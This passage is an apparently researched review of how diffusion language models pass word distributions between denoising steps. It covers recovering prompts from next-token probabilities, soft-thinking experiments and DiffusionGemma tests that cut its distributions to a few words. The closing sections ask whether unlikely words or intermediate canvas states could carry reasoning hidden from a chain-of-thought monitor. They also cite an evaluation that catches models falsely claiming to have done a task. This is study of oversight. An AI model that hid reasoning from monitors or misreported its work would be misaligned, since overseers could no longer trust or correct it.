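Uniform diffusion with predict and renoise, the token-based method most similar to churn 1, beat the SDM by 7 points on this puzzle. Because there are only 14 symbols, the puzzle's rules probably let a network correct a misread symbol from its neighbours, so extra information about each symbol helps less. With the hidden vector, the best model of each kind solved nearly every puzzle, and the SDM did so at any churn. The autoregressive model solved 3.1% because it had to fill in the cells in order.

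For ordinary prose, the paper uses OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measures the perplexity of generated text under GPT-2. It also measures the variety of the words, because repetitive text has low perplexity. One printed SDM sample repeats lines about "the Commandments" for most of its length and has a perplexity of 4.0, against 15.2 for real pages. When their text was as varied as real pages, the SDM reached a perplexity of 17.0, masked diffusion 16.9 and uniform diffusion 17.3, effectively a tie.

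All three needed adjustments to their logits to achieve this. The most effective one lowers a word's logit according to how often the word already appears in the draft. In an SDM, this count includes only the top word at each position. The SDM alone also needed a penalty against repeating the current top word at each position. An autoregressive model with similar adjustments scored 9.0, better than human writing, and Deschenaux and colleagues conclude that the test is not very informative about the quality of small models.

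The clearest practical advantage of distributions is in distillation, which trains a second network to produce similar results in fewer steps. The second network proposes clean text, the procedure adds noise to it, and training makes the result more like real text with noise added. This requires calculating how a small change in the proposal would change the noisy state. Dirichlet noise allows this calculation, while methods that randomly replace tokens have to approximate it.

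In 8 steps, the distilled SDM solved 32.1% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 6.3% for the original. The best distilled token model in the comparison reached 21.4% with 128 steps. Deschenaux and colleagues used test scores to choose the SDM's training configuration from 36 options, but even the worst reached 27.4%. The distilled SDM's accuracy levelled off at about 40%, below the original's 45.8% at 512 steps. Its programs were also much more alike, scoring 17.5 on a scale of structural variety, compared with 35.3 for the original at 512 steps.

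Distillation might also change what each sampling step passes to the next. Distillation training adds noise to the distilled network's whole proposed distribution, without first drawing one word from it. A sampler that did the same would pass the network's second choices to the next step even at churn 1. Deschenaux and colleagues do not say whether their sampler does this.

The largest of these networks has 168 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as TESS 2. Deschenaux and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold in large language models.

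## How much information unlikely words hold, and whether models use it

The probabilities that a language model computes at one position are usually enough to reconstruct the network's last hidden vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the few most likely words alone are not enough. When a distribution re-enters a network as an expected embedding, however, each word contributes only in proportion to its probability, and tests on left-to-right models suggest that many of them hardly use even the second most likely word.

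### From probabilities back to the hidden vector

A language model computes its logits from its last hidden vector r with a single matrix multiplication, z = U r, where U has one row uᵢ for each token. After softmax, the log-probability of token i is

log pᵢ = uᵢ · r − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

The last term is the same for every token, so it disappears when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

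log pᵢ − log pₖ = (uᵢ − uₖ) · r

Each difference is one linear equation in the numbers that make up r. If r has d numbers, then d + 1 probabilities give d equations, and anyone who knows U can solve them for r. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that someone who does not know U still obtains r multiplied by a fixed unknown matrix, and that this product contains all the information in r.

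Suppose the rows of U for *open*, *ajar*, *stuck* and *shut* are the two-number embeddings from the gate example, (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and r is (0.5, 0.2). The logits are 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and −1.0, and the probabilities are 0.412, 0.305, 0.226 and 0.056. The log of the ratio of the probabilities of *open* and *shut* is 2.0, which equals 4r₁, so r₁ is 0.5. For *ajar* and *shut* it is 1.7, which equals 3r₁ + r₂, so r₂ is 0.2. The probability of *stuck* gives no further information about r, because r₁ and r₂ are already known.

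The reconstruction fails if the equations are not independent, which happens when some change to r would raise all the chosen logits equally. It also needs precise probabilities, because rounding can erase the differences between very unlikely words. In practice, the linear relation holds well enough to measure from a model's outputs. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected distributions from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, whose vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. They found that the distributions varied in only about 4,096 independent directions, and used this number as their estimate of the length of the model's hidden vector.

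DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so naming the top word takes 18 bits. A hidden vector as long as the model's embeddings, with 2,816 numbers at 16 bits each, can hold about 45,000 bits. Recovering that vector doesn't require the probabilities of unlikely words in particular. The exact probabilities of the 2,817 most likely tokens would work as well as any others, but nobody monitoring a model reads that many candidates per position.

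The hidden vector can reveal a great deal about the text that produced it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give the same last hidden vector in a standard left-to-right model. They also compared every pair of vectors from 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no match. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the proof from hidden vectors to next-word distributions in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*.

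Both proofs assume numbers of unlimited precision. A vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has fewer possible values than there are prompts of 800 tokens, so some prompts of that length must share a vector. Even when a vector matches only one prompt, that prompt can be hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered whole prompts exactly, but their algorithm needs the hidden vectors at every position, and they leave recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

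### Recovering prompts from distributions

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to reconstruct prompts from next-word probabilities. For each of 2.3 million instructions, they recorded the log-probabilities that Llama 2 7B assigned to all 32,000 possible next tokens. They split each list of log-probabilities into 42 pieces, converted each piece into a vector, and trained T5, an existing text model, to write the instruction from those vectors.

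This inverter recovered 27% of unseen instructions word for word. The figure for the chat version of Llama 2 was 23%, with a BLEU score of 58. A second inverter, which received text sampled from the chat model instead of probabilities, recovered no instruction exactly and had a BLEU score of 26. The inverters recovered the general sense of a prompt better than its details. In tests with inserted personal information, they recovered 76% to 87% of country names but fewer than 2% of surnames.

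Morris and colleagues also trained smaller inverters that received only the k highest probabilities.

| Probabilities available | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 |
| All 32,000 | 38.5 |

The top 1,000 words held 98% of the probability on average, but removing the remaining 2% cut the score by almost half. Keeping only the top ten words gave no better a score than keeping only the top one.

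These scores depend on both the information available and how well the inverter uses it. Llama 2 7B's hidden vector has 4,096 numbers, so 10,000 exact probabilities should be more than enough to determine it, but the inverter still scored 8 points lower when given only those. It worked with 16-bit numbers and had to learn the linear relation.

Nazir and colleagues used that relation in their method. They took log-probabilities for a random set of d + 100 tokens, about 4,200 for Llama 2 7B, and subtracted a reference value to get a compact version of the hidden vector. They repeated this at each step of the model's answer and gave T5 the whole series of vectors. The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. The code prompts come from a collection that none of the inverters had trained on.

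| Input to the inverter | Test instructions | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text only (an earlier method) | 21.1 | 16.9 |
| Full distribution, one step (Morris and colleagues) | 23.4 | 8.2 |
| Compact vector, one step | 24.3 | 3.2 |
| Compact vectors, 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| Compact vectors, 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 |

A random set of 4,200 tokens has a 13% chance of including any particular word, so most of the values in the third row belong to unlikely words. Even so, its result on the test instructions matches the full distribution's. The second row comes from a version tuned for Llama 2 Chat, which may explain its lead on code prompts. The closest comparison is with the untuned version, which recovered 17.0% of instructions and 2.5% of code prompts, slightly less than the compact vector on both.

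Most of the improvement comes from following the model over many steps, partly because chat models tend to paraphrase the prompt in their answers, so the prompt's later words don't appear until further into the answer. The method did less well on Llama 3, where it recovered 33% of instructions and 22% of code prompts, and much less well on system messages, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. An inverter trained on one model also worked poorly on others.

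A trained inverter can therefore extract far more information from the unlikely words than a person could from a short list of words. But it was built to do this, and it received the probabilities on a log scale, where a change from one in a million to two in a million is as large as a change from 0.3 to 0.6.

### A limit on what the tail can change

An expected embedding weights words by their probabilities on the ordinary scale, where the same two changes differ by a factor of 300,000. This severely limits how much unlikely words can influence a network that takes it as input.

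Suppose that someone cuts off a tail with total probability τ and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Let H be the expected embedding of the words that remain and T the expected embedding of the tail alone, also rescaled. The full input is (1 − τ)H + τT, so the cut moves it by

|(1 − τ)H + τT − H| = τ · |T − H| ≤ τ · M

where M is the largest distance between any two token embeddings. The inequality holds because H and T are both averages of token embeddings, and two such averages cannot be further apart than the most distant pair of tokens.

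In distribution A of the gate example, cutting *stuck* and *shut* removes a tail of 0.10 and moves the input from (1.42, 0.42) to (1.67, 0.33), a distance of 0.26. The input could move by at most 0.4, which is the tail times the largest distance between two embeddings (4, between *open* and *shut*). With the same embeddings, cutting a tail of 2%, like the one whose removal lowered the inverter's score by almost half, could move the input by at most 0.08.

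The actual shift is often much smaller than the limit, because the tail is usually spread over many words whose embeddings partly cancel. If 1,000 equally likely tail words had embeddings of equal length in unrelated directions, their average would be about a thirtieth as long as one of them. Rounding can then remove the remaining shift. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores each number to within about 0.4%, so shifts smaller than that are often lost.

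The limit is weak when the tail is large. In Dirichlet flow matching with a large vocabulary, nearly all the probability is in the tail. The tail is also large when a prediction is uncertain and a monitor keeps only the top word, because every other word then counts as tail. If the top word has a probability of 0.40, τ is 0.60.

A small shift can also grow. A layer can multiply one direction of its input by 50 and drop the others, which would turn a shift of 0.02 along that direction into 1. Even modest amplification compounds over many denoising steps, so a difference that doubles at each step grows about a thousandfold in ten steps.

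In exact arithmetic, the expected embedding may even preserve everything. Many language models use the same table for input embeddings and for the rows of U. The expected embedding is then the gradient, with respect to r, of

log(exp(u₁ · r) + … + exp(u_N · r))

This function is strictly convex under the same independence condition as before, and the gradient of a strictly convex function never takes the same value at two points. Different hidden vectors therefore give different expected embeddings. In the earlier example, a distribution entirely on *ajar* had the same expected embedding as an even split between *open* and *stuck*, but a network with that shared table could not produce both distributions. Its logit for *ajar* is always the average of its logits for *open* and *stuck*, so *ajar* can never be more likely than both.

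It is therefore mathematically possible for the tail to matter, but that is no reason to think that it does. To use the tail, a network has to learn to amplify the right directions, and in the diffusion models of the earlier sections, training does not reward a step for encoding information for the next step to use.

### Soft thinking

Most tests of how networks respond to mixtures of words have used autoregressive models. Zhang and colleagues proposed one such method, soft thinking, in 2025. At each reasoning step, the model computes a distribution over the next word and takes the expected embedding as its next input instead of choosing a word. It returns to ordinary words for the final answer. The method needs no training, and Zhang and colleagues hoped that the mixture would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once.

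*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, tested on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Words, sampled | Words, always the likeliest | Soft thinking | Soft thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
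| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Soft thinking was worse than ordinary sampling for all three. To find out why, Wu and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with soft thinking on competition problems for nearly a million steps. They compared its next prediction after the mixture with its predictions after the top word alone and after the second word alone. The prediction after the mixture was usually almost the same as the one after the top word, and often completely different from the one after the second.

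They also looked inside the network at steps where the two leading words led to different continuations, and set the words' weights to 0.6 and 0.4. In the first two or three layers, the intermediate states contained traces of both continuations. In later layers, almost only the continuation of the more heavily weighted word remained. This makes the reasoning self-reinforcing, since a model that follows its top word at every step ends up almost always choosing the likeliest word, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text.

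These experiments did not test the far tail, because Wu and colleagues kept at most 30 words at each step and removed the least likely 5% of the probability from the model's input. They also saw exceptions in which the mixture produced a different result than the top word alone would have, and the reasoning gradually moved away from the most likely path.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) later repeated the main result by replacing individual mixtures with their top words during soft thinking in QwQ-32B. The hidden states before and after the swap had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was high partly because the mixtures were seldom very mixed, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a 96-to-4 split between two words.

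### Why mixtures collapse

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, tested inputs that were clearly mixed. He combined three words with obvious colours, such as *blood*, *grass* and *sky*, weighting the first at 50% and the others at 25% each, and asked the model what colour the input was. If the model's answers had matched these proportions, the probability of "red" would have been 50%, but it was 99.5%.

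Some of this comes from the architecture, but training makes it much worse. Backour scored how faithfully a network preserves the proportions of a mixture. A score of 1 means it preserves them perfectly, and 0 means its output switches abruptly at the halfway point. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13, while networks of the same design with random weights averaged 0.61. Larger trained models scored lower than smaller ones, and the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 0.63.

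Even a network that treated mixtures perfectly would lose them over repeated steps. Suppose the input is a fraction w of word A and 1 − w of word B, and each word on its own makes its own continuation exp(L) times as likely as the other's. If the network mixes the logits in proportion, the new fraction is

w′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−L · (2w − 1)))

Starting from a 60–40 mixture, the fraction develops as follows.

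| Strength of preference | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| L = 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

When L is above 2, meaning each word favours its own continuation by more than about 7.4 to 1, the leading word takes over. When L is below 2, every mixture drifts towards an even split, so a 70–30 mixture becomes indistinguishable from a 30–70 one. Backour measured L in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B and found that it was mostly above 2.

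The tail can also matter through collapse, which acts like a switch. A small change has little effect when one word is well ahead, but it decides the outcome near the halfway point. With L = 4, mixtures of 51–49 and 49–51 end up on opposite sides. A tail that moves the input by 2% could therefore change the result when two candidates are nearly tied, though the text would show only which one won. Backour did not test this with tail words.

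### Training models to use mixtures

All these models were trained on ordinary text, never on mixtures. *Soft thinking with noise*, in the last column of the benchmark table, works around this by adding random numbers to the log-probabilities before another softmax, so that the leading word varies as it would in sampling. It beat ordinary sampling by about 1 point or less. Wu and colleagues chose the noise level after trying several, so these small gains are weak evidence that the rest of the mixture helps. *CoTS* (2026) describes another method that needs no training. It blends the embedding of a sampled word with a mixture of the most likely candidates to keep the reasoning from drifting or repeating itself.

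Several groups have trained models on mixtures, but many have the trained model generate ordinary words. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on chains of noisy mixtures hundreds of steps long. Their best results came from training with mixtures and then generating ordinary words. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) blends mixtures with the embeddings of the correct words, but only during training. Mixtures may improve such models, but the finished models pass on only text.

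*SofT-GRPO* (2025) adapts reinforcement learning to models that reason in mixtures. It adds noise to each mixture because reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) identifies the lack of such variation as a main obstacle to training plain soft thinking. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), SofT-GRPO can do better than the same training with words when a model has several attempts at each problem, but it does not make the reasoning much shorter.

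The clearest evidence that training matters comes from models that feed back the hidden vector. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied Coconut, a method that replaces written reasoning with a series of such vectors, on logic puzzles designed to reward exploring several paths at once. GPT-2, which was trained on text before its Coconut training, solved 99.0% of the puzzles both with and without the vectors, because it had learned to find the answer directly from the question. A two-layer network trained from scratch on a simplified version solved 94.5% with the vectors and 13.8% without them. The original puzzles offer two possible answers, so 13.8% is worse than guessing, and some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. But the vectors of the from-scratch models also showed traces of several possible next steps, while those of the fine-tuned models did not.

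Diffusion models that receive distributions are closer to the second case, because they learn to use such inputs during training. Simplex Diffusion Models, for example, can benefit from receiving more than the top word, so the collapse in soft thinking need not carry over to them. Prompt recovery can show whether a distribution contains information, but not whether a network uses it. Testing that requires changing the distribution inside a running model and observing what happens, as Engels and colleagues did when they cut DiffusionGemma's distributions to a few words.

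## DiffusionGemma with its word distributions cut to a few words

DiffusionGemma's diffusion process runs over tokens, but the model also passes on expected embeddings as a second channel. Unlike the models in the soft-thinking experiments, it learned to take in these mixed embeddings during training. Even so, its benchmark scores did not fall when Engels, McDougall and colleagues cut the distributions to eight words per position.

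### A canvas of tokens and a second channel

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) describes it as an experimental open model built for speed. It is a diffusion version of Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of which are active for each token. The conversion used less than a tenth as many training tokens as Gemma 4 did.

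DiffusionGemma writes 256 tokens at a time. It fills a canvas with random tokens, refines them for at most 48 steps, freezes the result and starts on the next canvas. Most canvases need far fewer steps, and the average is about 12. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, a step works as follows:

1. The network reads the canvas, the finished text before it and the feedback from the previous step, and computes logits for all 256 positions.
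2. The sampler divides the logits by a temperature and applies softmax, which gives a sharpened distribution at each position.
3. A small feed-forward network transforms the expected embedding of each distribution. The result is the feedback for the next step.
4. The sampler draws a token from each distribution, keeps the tokens at the most certain positions and puts random tokens everywhere else.

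An entropy budget of 0.1 determines how many tokens stay. The sampler goes through the positions from most to least certain and keeps each token as long as the entropies of those already kept total no more than the budget. If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.30 and 1.20, the first three total 0.09, so the sampler also keeps the fourth. This raises the total to 0.39, so the fifth position gets a random token. The sampler selects again from scratch at the next step, so a token it kept earlier can still change.

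The canvas therefore contains no information about the probabilities the network assigned at an uncertain position. In the gate example, the network might give *open* 0.60 and *ajar* 0.30, and the canvas might then read "The gate is violin". Only the feedback passes *open* and *ajar* to the next step as the leading candidates.

In *DiffusionGemma Explained*, Gao rebuilds the model from its released weights and reports that it adds the feedback vector to the canvas token's embedding and normalises the sum. The main network therefore receives one vector of 2,816 numbers per position. TESS also combines its two inputs, by averaging them. In DiffusionGemma, a trained layer transforms the expected embedding before the addition, so the model could learn to keep the two inputs distinguishable. This layer has 7.8 million parameters, or 0.03% of the model's total.

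Gao suggests several reasons why the feedback helps, including that it shows how confident the previous step was. Gao also suggests that it helps the network identify which canvas tokens are random replacements, because those will not fit the distribution. A list of the eight most likely words works almost as well as the full distribution for identifying replacements, because a random token has only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of being on the list.

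He also mentions that the feedback may let the training signal flow from one step back to an earlier one. If so, the network could learn to shape its distributions to help later steps, which training does not reward in TESS or Simplex Diffusion Models. DiffusionGemma was also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers and could in principle have a similar effect.

The feedback starts at zero on every new canvas, because the model reads finished canvases back as plain text and passes no distribution from one canvas to the next. In the technical report's tests, answers with written reasoning averaged 4,001 tokens, or about 16 canvases.

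*Loopholing All the Way* (Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues, 2026) presents LAW, a model that relies on the second channel alone. LAW starts from random tokens, then passes on only expected embeddings and chooses words once, at the end. It solved 96.5% of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 91.0% for a comparable model that passes on tokens and a hidden vector, and 58.4% for one that passes on only tokens. Evidently, a model can work with distributions alone if it is built to do so. DiffusionGemma always has its canvas as well, so the results of tests on it may not apply to LAW. But LAW too can work with very sharp distributions. After training with randomly varied temperatures, it solved 48.8% of the GSM8K maths problems at a temperature of 0.1, the same sharpening as in the tests of Simplex Diffusion Models.

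DiffusionGemma can also run as an ordinary autoregressive model, without the canvas or feedback. The table compares both modes with the original Gemma 4. In all three cases, the model writes out its reasoning.

| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
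| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |
| Average tokens per answer | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |

The same weights do better when they generate text left to right, passing on only finished words, one at a time. That mode also makes about twenty times as many passes per token and writes longer answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feeding back distributions. It does suggest that any benefit from the distributions is too small to make up for having fewer passes.

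### Temperature and the size of the tail

The temperature in the second operation shrinks the tail before it reaches either channel. If τ is the temperature, the new probabilities are proportional to

exp(zᵢ / τ)

so the odds between any two words rise to the power 1/τ. At a temperature of 0.4 the power is 2.5, and odds of 10 to 1 become about 316 to 1.

DiffusionGemma's default schedule lowers the temperature linearly from 0.8 towards 0.4 over 48 steps. The technical report's formula gives a temperature of 0.71 at step 12, so a canvas that finishes then never gets close to 0.4. The table shows distribution A from the gate example at three temperatures from this schedule.

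| Temperature | open | ajar | stuck | shut | Odds of 10 to 1 become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.8 (step 1) | 0.662 | 0.278 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 18 to 1 |
| 0.71 (step 12) | 0.696 | 0.262 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 26 to 1 |
| 0.4 (end of schedule) | 0.847 | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 316 to 1 |

In a typical run, then, sharpening roughly halves the probability of the two least likely words here, and the second choice survives almost intact.

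Training has probably shrunk the tail more than temperature has. DiffusionGemma's last training stage combined reinforcement learning with a method for finishing in fewer steps. According to the technical report, this stage worked by steadily reducing the entropy of the model's predictions. Lower entropy lets more tokens fit into the budget at each step, and the number of tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20. Training for speed therefore also removed much of the uncertainty that the second channel could carry.

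By the end of a canvas, the tail holds almost no probability. The sampler stops early when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the top words have not changed since the previous step. It then outputs the top word at every position. If the entropy is in nats, 0.005 is about the entropy of a 99.94-to-0.06 split between two words.

### Flattening the unlikely words

Engels and colleagues wanted to know whether the feedback still works when it contains only words that a person could read. They did not simply delete the unlikely words. At each position, they left the logits of the chosen words unchanged and gave all the other words the same logit,

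c = ln(S / (V − k))

where S is the sum of exp(z) over the words outside the chosen set, V is the size of the vocabulary and k is the number of chosen words. This value keeps the total probability of the tail the same, so the chosen words also keep their exact probabilities.

The table shows the effect on distribution A at step 12, with a cutoff of 0.03.

| | open | ajar | stuck | shut | Expected embedding |
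|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.696 | 0.262 | 0.027 | 0.015 | (1.62, 0.32) |
| After | 0.696 | 0.262 | 0.021 | 0.021 | (1.61, 0.30) |

Like keeping the top two words, this cut preserves the difference between distributions A and B but erases the difference between *stuck* and *shut*. In the real vocabulary, the cut leaves the tail's probability spread evenly over about 262,000 words. The tail then adds the same average vector at every position, scaled by its total probability, so it carries no information about which unlikely words the network gave more probability.

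Cutting each distribution to eight words removes nearly all of the channel's capacity. Eight words and their probabilities take about 270 bits, with 18 bits for each word and 16 for each probability. A full distribution can reveal the hidden vector, which holds up to about 45,000 bits.

Engels and colleagues ran the altered model on standard benchmarks with two kinds of cut, one that keeps a fixed number of words and one that keeps every word above a certain probability. The altered model matched the unmodified one when it kept eight words, and also when it kept every word with a probability above 0.03. They call the second kind of cut "top p", but it differs from the top-p selection in SSD-LM. In reply to a reader's question, they confirmed that the cutoff applies to each word separately, so a higher value removes more words.

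The cutoff applies to the sharpened probabilities, so how much it removes depends on the step. If the network gives one word 80% and another 20%, sharpening at 0.71 leaves the second word with 12%, well above the cutoff. Sharpening at 0.4 leaves it with only 3%, close to the cutoff. Late in a long run, the cut can therefore remove a word that was fairly likely before sharpening.

Harsher cuts lowered the scores, though Engels and colleagues write in a summary of the work that the model kept "most performance" across the cuts. They caution that the network was not trained on flattened logits. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the missing words. Setting the feedback to zero would be less unusual, because the fine-tuning software that Google DeepMind released with the model does this for half of the training examples, and every canvas starts with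 zero feedback.

A few problems could also depend on the tail even if the average score doesn't change. If one problem in a hundred did, cutting the tail would lead to about two fewer correct answers on a benchmark of 200 questions, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Engels and colleagues list finding such problems as an open question.

A permanent cut might also reduce the computation needed to run the model. The full expected embedding at each position is a sum of 262,144 token embeddings, each weighted by its probability. With eight words, the sum is about 33,000 times shorter. According to the technical report, limiting the sampling step to the most likely words should make the model noticeably faster when it serves many users at once, with a negligible effect on quality. Developers could therefore have a commercial reason to choose the more readable version.

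### Repetitive loops under harsher cuts

Other researchers repeated the experiment in August 2026 and found a different explanation for the losses. Under the harsher cuts, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. They made the sampler gentler in three ways, and each change helped.

| Setting | Default | Gentler sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | 48 | 96 |
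| Temperature, from start to end | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy budget | 0.1 | 0.02 |

In the example with five positions, the smaller budget keeps two tokens instead of four. With these settings, most of the loops disappeared, and feedback with only the top word at each position did nearly as well as the full distribution.

The technical report lists loops among the model's limitations. It calls them "token stuttering", such as an endless "the the the", and attributes them to the small number of steps. Before the last training stage, loops were frequent when the model had only 48 steps. Once one repeated word fills the canvas, the network's predictions become very certain, and the stopping rule ends sampling as if the text were finished. A cut that makes loops more frequent can therefore cause many wrong answers without removing anything the network needed for its reasoning.

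The higher temperature makes the replication's result more convincing. A temperature of 1.0 does not sharpen the distributions, so keeping only the top word removes more of each distribution than it would under the default settings.

The extra steps are harder to interpret. With up to 96 steps and a stricter rule for keeping tokens, the model has more chances to work through the canvas, and the canvas may take over some of what the distributions did before. The replication shows that DiffusionGemma can solve these problems without its second choices, given enough steps. At the default speed, the second choices may still help, if only by stopping the text from collapsing into repetition. The same researchers also found a few tasks in which a second choice changed the answer.

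### Which words survive the cut

A short list of words helps a reader only if the words make sense. Engels and colleagues therefore examined the remaining words in 800 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' exchanges with a chatbot. They compared each word with the finished text and sorted it into one of five categories.

| Category | Relation to the finished text |
|---|---|
| Final token | the same token ends up at this position |
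| Adjacent token | the same token ends up at most 10 positions away |
| Similar to final | close in meaning to the token at this position |
| Similar to adjacent | close in meaning to a token nearby |
| Other | none of these |

Two tokens counted as close in meaning if one was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding table of a larger Gemma 4 model. There is an adjacent category because the model often settles on a word before settling on its exact position.

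With the cutoff at 0.03, more than 85% of the surviving words fell into one of the first four categories even at the first steps. One figure caption gives the cutoff as 0.3, evidently a misprint for 0.03, which is the value in the main text and the one that preserved accuracy in the benchmark tests.

Keeping eight words gave much messier results, especially at later steps. By then one word usually has nearly all the probability, and the other seven are included only because the rule always keeps eight. Engels and colleagues think these seven are probably noise but don't dismiss them, because the altered model still receives them and they could in principle carry hidden reasoning. The section on unlikely words gives a limit on their effect, which makes this possibility less worrying. If the top word has 99.9% of the probability, the other seven together can move the expected embedding by at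 most a thousandth of the largest distance between two token embeddings.

Some of the 85% could be chance matches. The four categories cover 21 positions with up to 51 acceptable tokens each, or at most 1,071 of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary, so a token drawn at random would fit at most about 0.4% of the time. Common words are much more likely to fit. If *the* makes up 5% of a text, it has about a 66% chance of appearing at least once among 21 positions, so an early guess of *the* would usually count as explained even if the model chose it only because it is common. Comparing the surviving words with the finished text of a different conversation would give a fairer baseline than random tokens.

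A word in one of the four categories can also matter for reasons that aren't visible in the finished text. For example, digits probably have other digits among their nearest neighbours, so an intermediate 7 could be counted as similar to a final 8, even though the difference may be crucial in a calculation.

Roughly a tenth of the words at the first steps fit no category. Engels and colleagues say many such words may still be understandable. Some could be guesses at a different phrasing of the sentence, and others could be intermediate results. They would like to see more work on words that the model gives high probability at some stage but that resemble nothing in the final text, which are the most important ones for monitoring.

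A monitor shown all of this would have to read 24,576 words for each canvas (eight words at 256 positions over 12 steps), 96 times as many as in the finished text. The cutoff at 0.03 would shorten the list considerably, because at later steps usually only the top word passes it. If the words are mostly early versions of the final text, a monitor might do almost as well with the final text alone.

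### Monitorability compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues tested this last possibility with a set of evaluations that Guan and colleagues released in 2025. In each one, an AI monitor reads a model's written reasoning and its answer, and tries to detect a fact about how the model reached that answer. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- In intervention tests, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answers, the monitor should be able to tell from the text that it had an influence.
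- Process tests use problems that have only a few possible routes to the solution, such as a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence of one of them.
- Outcome tests look for misbehaviour that the set-up makes certain. In one, the model has to interpret a chart, but the image is missing, so any claim to have done the task is false.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score, g-mean², as the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears no negative ones, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

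DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores, but the comparison uses only six of the 12 published datasets. It excludes five intervention tests because at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in the prompt, so a monitor had almost nothing to detect. It also excludes the only outcome test because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. The remaining four intervention tests and two process tests don't show how well a monitor would catch DiffusionGemma lying about its work.

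Selecting the problems on which a prompt change has an effect can distort the scores, because the selection favours problems where chance exaggerated the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same evaluations for another model, samples 30 answers with the change and 30 without it. To prevent this distortion, it uses separate sets of answers to choose the problems and to compute the score.

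DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 in every evaluation, and neither model has a setting that would let researchers equalise the length. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning should have lowered its score. At equal length, it might have scored higher than Gemma 4.

The other difference could have the opposite effect. The answers in these evaluations ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma passes only finished text from one canvas to the next, much as Gemma 4 does from one token to the next. Most of the reasoning the monitor needed may therefore have passed between canvases as readable text. Within a canvas, up to 48 steps can build on one another through the canvas and the distributions, and the monitor saw none of the intermediate states. Engels and colleagues accept that monitorability within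 a single canvas could be much lower. They propose new evaluations in which the model has to do all its reasoning in fewer than 256 tokens, and note that the question will matter more if later models use longer canvases.

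## DiffusionGemma outputs in which second-choice words affect the answer

Cutting DiffusionGemma's distributions to a few words per position hardly changes its average benchmark scores, but individual outputs can still depend on a less likely word. Researchers have published a handful of outputs in which second choices are visible or have a measurable effect. These second choices are among the most likely words at their positions, so a short list for each position would usually include them. It is harder to tell which second choices at different positions belong together, and some cases make sense only if the reader also sees when each word changed.

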